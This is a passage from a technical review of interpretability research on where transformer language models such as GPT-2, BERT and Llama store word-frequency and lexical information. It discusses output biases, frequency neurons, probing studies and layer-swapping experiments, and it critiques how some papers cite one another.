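The last term doesn't depend on the text, so it gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that this adjustment follows general word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2. The bias therefore points along a direction in the space of output vectors that corresponds to frequency.

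Removing the bias lowered the model's average next-word probabilities for common words and raised them for rare words, measured over 5,000 texts. The table shows the KL divergence between these averages and the word frequencies in the training data, along with the effect on generated text. Diversity is the average share of one- to four-word sequences that are distinct. MAUVE measures how closely generated texts resemble human ones, and the best score is 1.

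| GPT-2 size | KL from corpus frequencies, with bias → without | Perplexity | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 → 0.83 | 19.4 → 65.9 | 0.49 → 0.32 | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.14 → 0.34 | 14.6 → 21.3 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.90 → 0.06 |
| Large | 0.14 → 0.17 | 12.7 → 13.6 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
| XL | 0.14 → 0.17 | 11.4 → 12.1 | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.90 → 0.86 |

Without the bias, the small model produced text full of proper names, repeated phrases and ungrammatical passages. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that losing punctuation and the end-of-text token, which are both very frequent, may contribute to this.

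Weakening the bias instead of removing it can help a large model. Halving it in GPT-2 large raised diversity from 0.47 to 0.50 and left MAUVE about the same (0.90 and 0.91). In the small model, reducing the bias to 60% raised diversity to 0.59, but MAUVE fell to 0.18. The benefit also depended on excluding the least probable words at each step. When the large model could draw any word, halving the bias reduced MAUVE from 0.77 to 0.53.

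The bias matters much less in the two larger models, so most of their frequency information must be elsewhere. Even in a small model, the bias may not hold all of it. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the activations contain almost no frequency information before the head adds the bias, because in BERT the activations and the bias are nearly at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. But random directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.03, and a long activation vector can affect the scores even when the cosine is small.

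Fine-tuning can also make the bias reflect a task's word frequencies. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The correlation between words' bonuses and their frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with their frequencies in the original training data fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore puts some task vocabulary in the prediction head, where a search limited to the layers would miss it.

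This can't have happened in the adapter experiment if the normalisation weights stayed frozen, as the parameter count suggests. Both tasks then had the same fixed bonuses, so the difference in vocabulary had to come from the adapters and the inputs. An adapter can have a similar effect to the bias, because its last step also adds 768 learned constants. The residual stream carries these constants to the head, where they raise or lower each word's score in much the same way in every context.

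### A bias for every word

A more obvious place for word frequency is a bias with one entry per word, added after the output matrix. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, show why. With $\phi$ for the model's representation of the preceding text and $b_v$ for the word's own constant, the probability of the next word splits into two factors:

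$$p(v\mid\text{context})\;\propto\;e^{w_v\cdot\phi}\times e^{b_v}.$$

Only the first factor depends on the context. If $b_v$ is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency, the second factor is exactly that frequency (the unigram distribution), and the first only has to adjust it for the context. In the earlier example, "the" is 2,500 times as common as "laptop" in general text. If the context favours "laptop" by a factor of 5,000, "laptop" is twice as likely as "the" to come next.

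Meister and colleagues trained some translation models with the bias starting at these frequency-based values, and others with the bias starting at zero or absent. The frequency-based start gave translations that were as good or better on five of six datasets, and better scores early in training on five. When the bias started at zero, it stayed close to zero throughout training. Even without the bias, those models gave frequent words higher probabilities, so they had learned word frequency somewhere else.

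This doesn't conflict with the result for GPT-2, which has no word-by-word bias. Kobayashi and colleagues studied the normalisation bias, which acts before the output matrix and has one entry per dimension of the activation. BERT has both biases. In BERT base, removing the normalisation bias raised the KL divergence from 0.20 to 0.39, while removing the word-by-word bias raised it only to 0.23, so BERT too makes little use of the word-by-word bias. The translation models may also have stored frequency in a normalisation bias, but Meister and colleagues didn't test this. It is unknown why training favours the normalisation bias, which has fewer entries.

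### Late neurons and dimensions that adjust common words

Many newer models can't use GPT-2's method because their final normalisation has no bias. This is true of five of the eight models studied in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025). All eight have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and in each one a few dimensions of the final activation take extreme values for most inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120.

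Setting those 36 dimensions to zero lowered Pythia's accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different words it used from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random dimensions to zero had almost no effect. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed everything except the original 36, the model most often predicted "the". Five of the eight models behaved like this, including four without a normalisation bias.

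The extreme dimensions seem to act as a constant. When Pythia correctly predicted "States", they still raised the score of "the" about as much as when "the" was correct, so the other dimensions had to outweigh them. The extreme dimensions also tend to coincide with the strongest output directions of the last feed-forward block. In Llama 3, which has no normalisation bias, this block appears to be their only source.

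Individual neurons in the last feed-forward block adjust common words more flexibly. A neuron here is one entry in the long list of numbers inside the block. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the measurement while cancelling any change related to word frequency. Let $v$ be the list of log word frequencies with their mean subtracted, $l$ the word scores before the replacement and $l'$ the scores after it. The corrected scores are

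$$\tilde l=l'+\frac{(l-l')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

If the effect on the loss mostly disappears after this correction, the neuron works by raising or lowering the probability of words according to their frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in the smallest GPT-2 and two Pythia models. When one neuron in Pythia-410M becomes more active, it lowers the scores of common words and raises those of rare ones. This brings the output closer to general word frequencies, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common words too often.

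Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, used a similar replacement test on rare words. About 1% of the neurons in the last feed-forward block had an unusually large influence on rare words, but no such group stood out for common words. The influential neurons tended to activate together, though they didn't form clear clusters within the block. A single neuron would therefore capture only part of the effect, so swapping or removing a whole module is a sensible first test.

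These studies concern general frequency, but *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in later layers that raise or lower the probability of a group of related words, such as years. A restaurant adapter would need to do something similar for words like "pub" and "cheap".

The evidence from neurons has a serious gap because Stolfo et al. and Liu et al. tested only the last layer. Stolfo et al. chose it because it acts on the prediction head without passing through other layers. These results show that late modules can adjust word frequency, but they don't rule out that earlier modules do too.

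### Common words in the early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found the strongest preference for common words in the early layers. To see what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, they used a tuned lens, which trains a simple converter for each layer's output and passes the result through the model's own prediction head. After layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% after the last layer. Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions.

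This needn't mean that layer 1 stores word frequencies. A converter trained to match the final output does best by favouring common words when the activation contains little other useful information, and Pythia's head adds its own bias. Gupta and colleagues trained a converter with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early-layer predictions. Llama 3, which has no normalisation bias, showed a similar trend, so neither explanation seems sufficient alone. But the converter has its own constants, and the experiment doesn't show that the network itself uses frequency information from layer 1.

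In the same study, when the final prediction of Pythia-6.9B or Llama 3 was a word such as "the", that word first became the top prediction around layer 5 of 32 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20, and they include most of the words that distinguish laptops from restaurants.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a swap. While Pythia answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its activation at the answer position with one from a task of judging whether a review is positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they replaced the activation in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a late layer. Late activations therefore determine which task's vocabulary appears. However, this test replaces everything the network has computed at that position, while an adapter swap changes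 only one contribution to it.

### Why late modules might matter most for a task's vocabulary

One hypothesis is that a late module has more influence on a task's vocabulary because few layers remain to change what it adds. If a swap in layer $k$ changes that layer's output by $\delta$, the final activation changes by

$$\Delta h_{12}=\delta+\sum_{j=k+1}^{12}\Delta c_j,$$

where $\Delta c_j$ is the resulting change in what layer $j$ adds. The first term reaches the head from any depth, but the sum depends on how many layers come later. After a swap in layer 3, nine layers can respond by cancelling the change, amplifying it or turning it into something else, but after a swap in layer 11 only one can.

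Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide some support in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, using a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, but it affected the next-word probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current word. A module there would therefore influence word choice fairly directly.

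The adapter results only partly fit the hypothesis. The largest loss of restaurant vocabulary was at layer 11, whereas the simplest form of the hypothesis predicts layer 12, though that difference may be chance. The hypothesis also doesn't explain the large gain in laptop vocabulary at layer 1, unless the later layers amplified the change.

The first test would repeat each swap while holding the contributions of all later layers at their original values, which leaves only $\delta$. If this direct effect on the restaurant score is as large at layer 3 as at layer 11, later layers must normally cancel the early change. If it is small at layer 3, the early module wasn't adding much restaurant vocabulary. The hypothesis as stated predicts the first result.

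The correction that Stolfo and colleagues used could then separate the two kinds of frequency. An experimenter would replace $v$ with the difference between the two tasks' log word frequencies, adding a small amount to each count to avoid zero frequencies. If cancelling changes along this direction removed most of a swap's effect, the module would mainly be shifting the balance between the two vocabularies. Repeating the test with general frequencies would show how much of the effect comes from words that are common everywhere.

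A further experiment would give each task its own word-by-word bias, set in advance to $\log\big(f_{\text{task}}(w)/f(w)\big)$ with the same small addition. The experimenter would train the adapters with these biases and repeat the twelve swaps, keeping the restaurant bias each time. The adapters would then no longer need to learn which words are common in each task. If the late module's main role was to store that information, the 14.7-point loss at layer 11 should shrink sharply. If the loss stayed about the same, the module would have to be contributing something else, such as choosing the right word for a particular restaurant.

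## Do probing studies put lexical information at the same depth?

Probing studies mostly find that a text's words are easiest to identify from a transformer's lower layers, while swapping adapters in GPT-2 changed the output's vocabulary most in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues say their result agrees with earlier probing work, but the paper they cite reports nearly the opposite. Both findings can be correct, because probes test for the input words, while swapping adapters changes the output words.

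### What the cited paper measured

Zhang and colleagues call the pattern in their restaurant scores consistent with findings that "bag-of-word information is mainly captured by higher transformer layers", while lower layers capture surface and syntactic information. A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order, so it contains the same information as the counts behind word-frequency similarity. The claim rests on a citation of Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*

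Jawahar and colleagues trained probes on each layer of the pretrained 12-layer BERT. The probes used only the activation at the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. This activation serves as a summary of the text. Two of their ten tests concern surface features. In the word-content test, the probe identifies which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, and in the sentence-length test, it predicts roughly how long the sentence is.

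In a separate experiment, they tried to reproduce the same activation from the sentence's words. The table gives the error when they used only word counts (a bag of words) and when they also used each word's place in the syntax tree.

| Layer | Word content (%) | Sentence length (%) | Error, bag of words | Error, syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 93.9 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 96.2 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
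| 4 | 69.8 | 94.2 | 0.0039 | 0.0037 |
| 6 | 63.5 | 88.4 | 0.0108 | 0.0081 |
| 8 | 51.1 | 82.9 | 0.0221 | 0.0155 |
| 11 | 42.8 | 73.9 | 0.0422 | 0.0319 |
| 12 | 49.1 | 69.5 | 0.0348 | 0.0278 |

Probes recover word content best at layer 4 and sentence length best at layer 3. The adapter swap removed the most restaurant vocabulary at layer 11, which has the lowest word-content score of any layer except layer 1.

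The low score at layer 1 probably comes from the choice of position. The marker is the same in every text, so information about the other words can reach its activation only through attention, and after one layer attention has been applied only once. The other words are still easy to find at their own positions.

As a control, Jawahar and colleagues ran the probes on a BERT with random weights. Its word-content score was at most 0.5% in any layer, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the trained network had learned to collect information about words at the marker. On sentence length, the random network scored about 91% to 92% in every layer. The trained network scored lower from layer 6 up, and was 21.4 points lower at layer 12. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the upper layers store more complex information and less about basic features such as length.

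### What "bag-of-words" means in that paper

The term appears only in the experiment on reproducing activations. For a sentence whose $i$-th word has the input vector $x_i$, the approximation has the form

$$\hat h = M\sum_i (A x_i)\otimes r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a list of numbers for the word's role in the sentence, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. Training adjusts the matrices $A$ and $M$ and the role lists to bring $\hat h$ as close as possible to BERT's real activation. A role can be the word's position from the left, for example, or its place in the syntax tree. In the bag-of-words version every word has the same role $r$, so the sum simplifies to

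$$\hat h = M\Big(\big(A\sum_w c_w x_w\big)\otimes r\Big),$$

with $c_w$ for the number of times word $w$ occurs. This approximation depends on the word counts and nothing else. A large error means that the counts leave much of the activation unexplained.

The error is 70 times as large at layer 11 as at layer 1, but that ratio probably overstates the difference. If the marker's activation hardly varies between sentences at layer 1, almost any method would approximate it well there.

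Comparing the two versions within one layer avoids this problem. In layers 2 to 4, the bag-of-words error is at most 9% larger than the syntax-tree error. From layer 6 up, it is 25% to 43% larger, and in each of these layers the bag of words has the largest error of the six schemes that Jawahar and colleagues tried. The bag of words therefore describes the upper layers relatively poorly, and the paper does not support the claim that Zhang and colleagues cite it for.

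A more charitable reading is that Zhang and colleagues used "bag-of-words" loosely, to mean what a text is about. Jawahar and colleagues' findings give this reading some support, because they summarise them as surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, and laptop and restaurant vocabulary differ partly in meaning. But none of their five semantic tests concerns a text's topic. The tests cover the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, whether the object is singular or plural, whether a noun or verb has been replaced at random, and whether two joined clauses have been swapped.

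The test for a replaced word comes closest to measuring vocabulary choice, because it depends on which words suit a context. Probe accuracy on this test rises from 49.9% at layer 1, no better than guessing, to 65.2% at layer 12. This gives the charitable reading a little support, though detecting a word that doesn't fit is very different from supplying the right one.

The mistaken citation doesn't affect the swap measurements, but it means they lack the independent confirmation that Zhang and colleagues describe. Evidence for the late peak in GPT-2 therefore has to come from the swap experiment and later work.

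### How firm is the order from surface to meaning?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) is a second well-known source for the idea that a transformer processes language in stages. It reports that the BERT layers most responsible for each kind of information follow the order of steps in older language-processing software: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

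The scores that Jawahar and colleagues report clearly support only the first step of their ordering. Both surface tests peak by layer 4, and all the others peak at layer 6 or above. The syntactic tests peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic tests at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. The syntactic test of word order peaks three layers later than the semantic test of whether the subject is plural. Some peaks also mean very little. For example, accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12.

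In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence using GridLoc, a probe that accounts for a token's position as well as the layer. They argue that depth alone does not fully explain how BERT is organised. Position matters for the word-content score at layer 1, for example, which would be much higher if the probe read each word at its own position.

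On vocabulary, probing studies provide good evidence that surface information is easy to decode from BERT's lower layers. They provide much weaker evidence that the layers above follow a fixed sequence of stages, and none that later layers store word counts.

### Words that go in and words that come out

In GPT-2, the activation at each position starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Suppose the model has written "The Vaults is a moderately priced" and the next word should be "pub". A probe for lexical information at the last position tests whether "priced" can be decoded from the activation, while word-frequency similarity depends on whether the model writes "pub" next. By layer 11 the activation has to predict "pub", but "priced" no longer has to be easy to decode.

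Restaurant descriptions copy names and other words from their inputs, so a word the model needs to produce, such as "pub", may already have appeared earlier in the text. But attention then has to bring it from there, and a probe that reads only the current word would miss it.

BERT has even less need to keep a sentence's words at its start marker. Pretraining uses that position to decide whether one sentence follows another, while BERT predicts missing words at their own positions. A drop in word content at the marker is therefore weak evidence about whether the late layers help choose words elsewhere.

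A probe also reads the whole running total, while a swap replaces one contribution to it. A word from the input can therefore remain readable at layer 11 even if that layer's modules contribute nothing to it. Conversely, an adapter's weights may contain the word "pub" even though no activation contains it when the model processes a text about laptops.

Finally, Jawahar and colleagues probed pretrained BERT, which had not learned either writing task. Their scores show where it carries information about sentences in general, whereas the swap tests what a particular module learned about restaurants.

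### Newer probes of the input words

Later work confirms the early peak in a much wider range of models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. The probes used the activation at the word's own position to predict its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense.

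A linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries, identified the dictionary form of English words with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers. Accuracy fell with depth in every model family, most in BERT and similar models, more gradually in GPT-2 and other small text generators, and least in large ones. In Turkish, where one word can take many forms, accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.25. Inflection stayed readable at every depth, with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English.

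A small neural network probe did only slightly better than the linear probe on dictionary forms, and its accuracy fell in a similar way, so the word's identity doesn't simply move into a form that a linear probe misses. The drop may still partly reflect the difficulty of the test, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections, and Li and Subramani found that rare words accounted for most of the errors.

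Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. A probe can only succeed by recognising the word form and memorising its label. For dictionary forms, accuracy was hardly higher on the real labels than on the random ones. They conclude that the high early accuracy comes mainly from surface correlations, not from organised lexical structure. Surface form is what matters for a comparison with the swap. If a probe scores about 0.9 on the real labels and nearly as high on random ones, the activation must identify the word quite precisely.

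In the middle layers, their probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream, which is the running total, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from the output of the attention heads, which is a single contribution to it. Most of the information these layers hold about the current word therefore does not come from their own attention heads.

Li and Subramani also followed two models through pretraining. Probing accuracy for dictionary forms was highest early and tended to decline with further training. As with sentence length in BERT, information about the input can become harder to recover as a network gets better at its own task.

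The decline isn't always steady. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on two text-embedding models for search, to identify the exact input token. Tokens were easy to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. They became partly identifiable again in later layers, then less so near the end.

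Lexical information is weakest across roughly the middle half of each model. Tests of meaning such as classification and retrieval also gave poor results there, so the network had not simply replaced information about wording with information about meaning. Rizwan and colleagues describe this stage as a transition in which surface form weakens before meaning is fully organised.

They did not test GPT-2, and it is unclear why their curve recovers while the averages from Li and Subramani mostly fall. The two groups used different models, and one looked for an exact token while the other looked for a dictionary form. But both found that the current word is easier to read near the input than near the output, which is the reverse of the restaurant scores.

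Rizwan and colleagues also found that a text's wording still affects activations where a probe recovers it poorly. They compared a sentence's activation with those of a paraphrase and of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The similarly worded sentence was often the closer match, most of all in the middle layers. The effect was weaker in higher layers but did not disappear.

The effect reaches the output too. Changing one fact in a model's weights also changed the most likely next token for 56.6% of prompts about unrelated facts when they were worded like the edited prompt, and for 49.3% when they were worded differently. Input words and output words are thus separate things to measure, but a change to the weights can affect the output through how it treats particular input words. An adapter swap in a low layer could do the same.

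### Probing for the next word

A probe can also test for output words. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used probes this way to compare three versions of ELMo, an early language model that predicts the next word in one direction and the previous word in the other. Two versions were recurrent networks, an older design that processes words one at a time, and the third was a six-layer transformer. The researchers froze each network and trained a new classifier on every layer to predict the neighbouring words.

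In the recurrent networks, higher layers consistently predicted words better. In the transformer, the top layer predicted them best, but the layers below it showed no steady improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformer layers do not become steadily more task-specific with depth.

The "task" in this conclusion is pretraining, so it doesn't bear directly on laptops and restaurants. It does weaken the general argument that a late module must hold task knowledge because later layers are always more specialised. The top-layer result is less surprising given that the network's original classifier used that layer as input throughout training. Still, the next and previous words in ELMo's transformer were easiest to predict from the last layer, whereas Jawahar and colleagues found that word content at BERT's start marker was easiest to read at layer 4 of 12.

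Liu and colleagues also ran seventeen linguistic tests, such as identifying parts of speech, on these networks and others. The best transformer layer for each test was usually near the middle. Across the ELMo versions, layers that predicted words better tended to do worse on the linguistic tests. The researchers attribute this to the fixed size of an activation, since preparing the prediction leaves less room for general information about the text. If so, input words should become harder to read from the activations as the network forms its prediction.

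### Training only the early, middle or late layers

Probing can't show where new lexical knowledge is easiest to add. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested this directly in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* by freezing the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and training LoRA adapters either in all its layers or in a block of eight early, middle or late layers.

In the lexical task, the model had to learn 25 invented words, such as "daxel" for bird, from ten examples each. The other four tasks were learning facts about invented places and people, taking a set action in certain situations, predicting the effect of a cause, and judging whether a procedure is complete. The table shows acquisition, which is the accuracy on new direct questions and paraphrases, averaged over three training runs.

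| What the model learned | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a new word | 99.7% | 97.2% | 86.4% | 76.3% |
| A new fact | 89.6% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| When to take a set action | 94.0% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| A cause and its effect | 100.0% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| Whether a procedure is complete | 82.7% | 74.9% | 75.6% | 60.0% |

Early adapters learned new words almost as well as a full set, and 20.9 points better than late adapters. For new facts, late adapters did better than early ones. The number of trainable parameters can't explain these differences, since each block had the same number of layers and the same adapter size.

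Early adapters also did best at rejecting wrong uses of a new word, for example by answering no to "Is a daxel a chair?". They got 68.0% of these right, compared with 33.7% for late adapters and 39.7% for adapters in all layers. But they did worst at applying the word in new kinds of question, scoring 40.6%, compared with 55.0% for late adapters and 84.9% for adapters in all layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that early layers can acquire a new word but that using it broadly requires changes throughout the network.

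The second part of that conclusion is shaky. In a control experiment, they trained early adapters of the same size in the same number of layers, and the score on new kinds of question rose from 40.6% to 64.2%, higher than for middle or late adapters, with a standard deviation of 22.2 points between runs. The score for rejecting wrong uses fell from 68.0% to 46.4%. Acquisition hardly changed (97.5%), and the ranking of the three blocks on it stayed the same. The advantage of early layers in learning the word is therefore the more reliable result.

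Early adapters beat late ones at learning new words in four of five models, by 5.2 to 20.8 points, but in Qwen2.5-14B they did worse by 47.7 points. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the amount of training data to suit Llama and used the same amount for the other models, which may explain some of the variation. Still, such a large reversal in one of only five models rules out a general law that lexical learning works best in early layers.

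The results in Llama fit the distinction between input and output words quite well. "Daxel" is new to the model but appears in the question, and the answer, "bird", is a word it can already produce. An early adapter could make the activation for "daxel" resemble the one for "bird" and leave the rest to the frozen layers. For a new fact, such as the capital of an invented country, the model has to write an invented name. The set actions are also answers it had no reason to give before training. Of the three blocks, late adapters did best on both the new facts and the set actions.

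This interpretation is based on a few tasks that also differ in other ways. A new fact, for example, also requires the model to recognise an unfamiliar country in the question. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could teach the same invented word in both directions. One model would learn to answer "bird" when asked what a daxel is, and another to answer "daxel" when asked for the new word for a bird. If the distinction is right, early adapters should do better at the first task and late adapters at the second.

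The restaurant module in GPT-2 could learn both to read inputs in an unfamiliar notation and to write about pubs and prices. Word-frequency similarity measures only the writing, so it would favour late layers even if an early module was important for reading the input.

The two kinds of probe could show whether this happens. Before and after each swap, an experimenter would train two probes at each layer of GPT-2 as it writes restaurant descriptions, one to identify the current word and one to predict the next. If a late swap mainly damages prediction of the next word and an early swap mainly damages identification of the current word, the same network would show both patterns. If early and late swaps damage both equally, the difference between input and output words would not explain why the probing and swapping results differ.

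## How far can a swap be trusted to find the right layer?

Swaps, probes and ablations often point to different layers. Each can be tested on a network where the experimenter already knows which layers hold the knowledge. Dankers and Titov did this with the random false labels they used to study memorisation, and swapping identified the right layers almost every time. But when they let training store the false labels in any layer, swapping a single layer rarely removed much of the memorisation. A small effect is therefore fairly good evidence that the network can do without a layer's version of a module, but a large effect is weaker evidence that the layer holds the knowledge, because a poor fit between modules could also cause it.

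### A test with a known answer

Dankers and Titov trained each model on two tasks at once. Training on the first task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, could change every layer. Training on the second, in which 15% of the labels were false, could change only one pair of layers, either 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. The model's memory of the false labels therefore had to depend on that pair. They tested nine second tasks with each of the three pairs in four 12-layer models, giving 108 cases, each with a single random seed.

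They compared four ways of ranking the layers:

- *Swapping* copies in layers from a model trained on the correct labels.
- *Retraining* resets layers to their pretrained weights and trains them again on correctly labelled examples only, with the other layers frozen.
- *Gradients* measure how far each layer's weights would move in a first step towards forgetting the false labels.
- *Probing* trains a classifier on each layer to recognise mislabelled examples, and credits a layer with any improvement over the layer below.

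The top-ranked layer almost always belonged to the right pair with swapping and retraining, but only a little over 60% of the time with gradients and probing. That is still well above the one in six expected from guessing. For Pythia, one of the four models, gradients barely beat guessing.

Dankers and Titov caution that this setup suits swapping and retraining unusually well. Both methods change whole layers, and the experimenters had let only certain whole layers learn from the false labels. Replacing the other layers could therefore remove little of what the model had learned from those labels.

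The result is evidence that swapping doesn't always favour one end of the network, at least in classifiers. If late swaps always did the most damage, swapping would have picked layers 11 and 12 even when the false labels were in layers 1 and 2. But the test doesn't measure how well swapping works when many layers share the knowledge. The adapter experiment on GPT-2 also put task B's private module in a known layer, but the shared modules could learn about restaurants too, so there was no known answer to check the swaps against.

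### When training can put knowledge anywhere

In their main experiment, Dankers and Titov fine-tuned all the layers on each of 12 tasks separately. In most combinations of model and task, changing even the most influential single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. For the model OPT, they show two tasks in detail, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. In both, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to undo the memorisation completely. The network still worked after the swaps, with an average error of only 0.3% on correctly labelled examples.

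Early layers generally mattered more, most clearly in tests of language understanding, but the pattern depended on the task. For film reviews, the first layers and some middle layers were important. For one hate speech dataset, the effect rose slightly in the deeper layers.

These differences are unlikely to be noise, because the tasks that relied on earlier layers in one model largely did so in the other three. With retraining, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.85. The tasks also came in a similar order in a 24-layer version of OPT, but there the middle layers mattered most and the lowest layers much less. A layer map for one task in the smallest GPT-2 may therefore not hold for another task or a bigger model.

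The maps are also less precise than they look. Dankers and Titov swapped every run of neighbouring layers, from one layer to all twelve, and scored each layer by averaging over the runs that included it. Among runs of six, only layers 1 to 6 include layer 1, so that part of layer 1's score reflects swapping the whole lower half. The scores are therefore better evidence about the early layers as a group than about any one of them.

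In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found a similar spread in image classifiers trained with 10% false labels. The networks reproduced fewer than 20% of these labels until the 30th of 50 passes through the data, but restoring a single layer's weights from before that pass generally didn't remove the memorised labels.

In one network, they also set neurons to zero one by one until the model changed its answer to a given example. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled example and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the neurons were scattered over several layers. If a few neurons spread over many layers store each label, there is no single right layer to find.

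Maini and colleagues also explain why a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. They reset one layer, froze the rest and retrained that layer on correctly labelled examples. If the network still gives the false labels, the layer must be redundant for them, because it was retrained without them. If the false labels disappear, the original layer need not have stored them, since retraining may have reached a different solution. In a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% at one stage of retraining a layer but ended below 10%, so stopping earlier would have led to the opposite conclusion about that layer.

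Dankers and Titov also consider swapping more reliable for ruling layers out than for ruling them in. In the GPT-2 experiment, the 1.4-point loss at layer 3 is fairly good evidence that the network didn't depend on its private module there for restaurant vocabulary. The 14.7-point loss at layer 11 is weaker evidence that the module there stored that vocabulary. But a dispensable layer may still hold relevant knowledge. In the 12-task experiment, nearly every layer was dispensable by itself, although the false labels had to be stored somewhere among them.

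### Copying a layer or exchanging two

The result of a swap also depends on how the experimenter performs it. Garcia compared two ways of swapping layers within one model. *Replacement* copies one layer's weights over another's, so the model runs the first layer twice and loses the second. This tests whether the first layer can substitute for the second. *Interchange* swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run but in a different order. This tests whether their order matters. Garcia scored both methods with swap-KL.

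Interchange and replacement agree in the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, where both give a swap-KL of about 0.036 for the most similar pair, layers 5 and 6. (Layer numbers here are one higher than Garcia's, which start at 0.) The two methods disagree in Qwen3-8B, where interchange gives 0.056 for layers 26 and 27 and replacement gives 0.334. Of its 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, 18 score below 0.10 with interchange and none do with replacement.

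Garcia then used each method to choose layers to remove, and measured the rise in perplexity:

| Layers removed | Qwen3-8B, interchange | Qwen3-8B, replacement | Llama-3.1-8B, interchange | Llama-3.1-8B, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | 85.0% | 84.7% |

In Qwen3-8B, the choice of method has a large effect. The first layer removed is 18 of 36 with interchange and 33 with replacement. The comparison for three and five layers is somewhat biased toward interchange, because Garcia restricted those removals to a region of similar layers. When Garcia spread them out, the increases were 15.3% and 55.1%, still far below those for replacement.

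In Llama, the two methods tied even though they selected different layers. For three removals, interchange selected layers 25 to 27 and replacement selected layers 10 to 12, with nearly the same loss in performance, so there may be no single region that a correct method would have to find.

A measure can also rank layers well overall but put a poor candidate first. In a smaller test on Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between a pair's distance and the damage from removing a layer was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for interchange, yet replacement's top-ranked layer was a much worse choice than interchange's. For GPT-2-Medium, Garcia reports a correlation of −0.23 and takes it as support for the measure. But as Garcia describes the calculation, a negative value would mean that removing layers from the more similar pairs tended to do more damage.

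The result also depends on the test text. In GPT-2-Medium, the most similar pair of layers was 5 and 6 on a varied set of prompts but 2 and 3 on Wikipedia text alone, even though the two rankings agreed closely overall (a correlation of at least 0.92). The GPT-2 adapter experiment used one set of restaurant inputs, so its exact peak at layer 11 could shift with a different set.

The direction of a swap between tasks also matters. In Qwen3-8B, copying layer $i$ over layer $j$ and copying $j$ over $i$ typically gave swap-KL values that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Zhang and colleagues put laptop modules into restaurant models but did not do the reverse.

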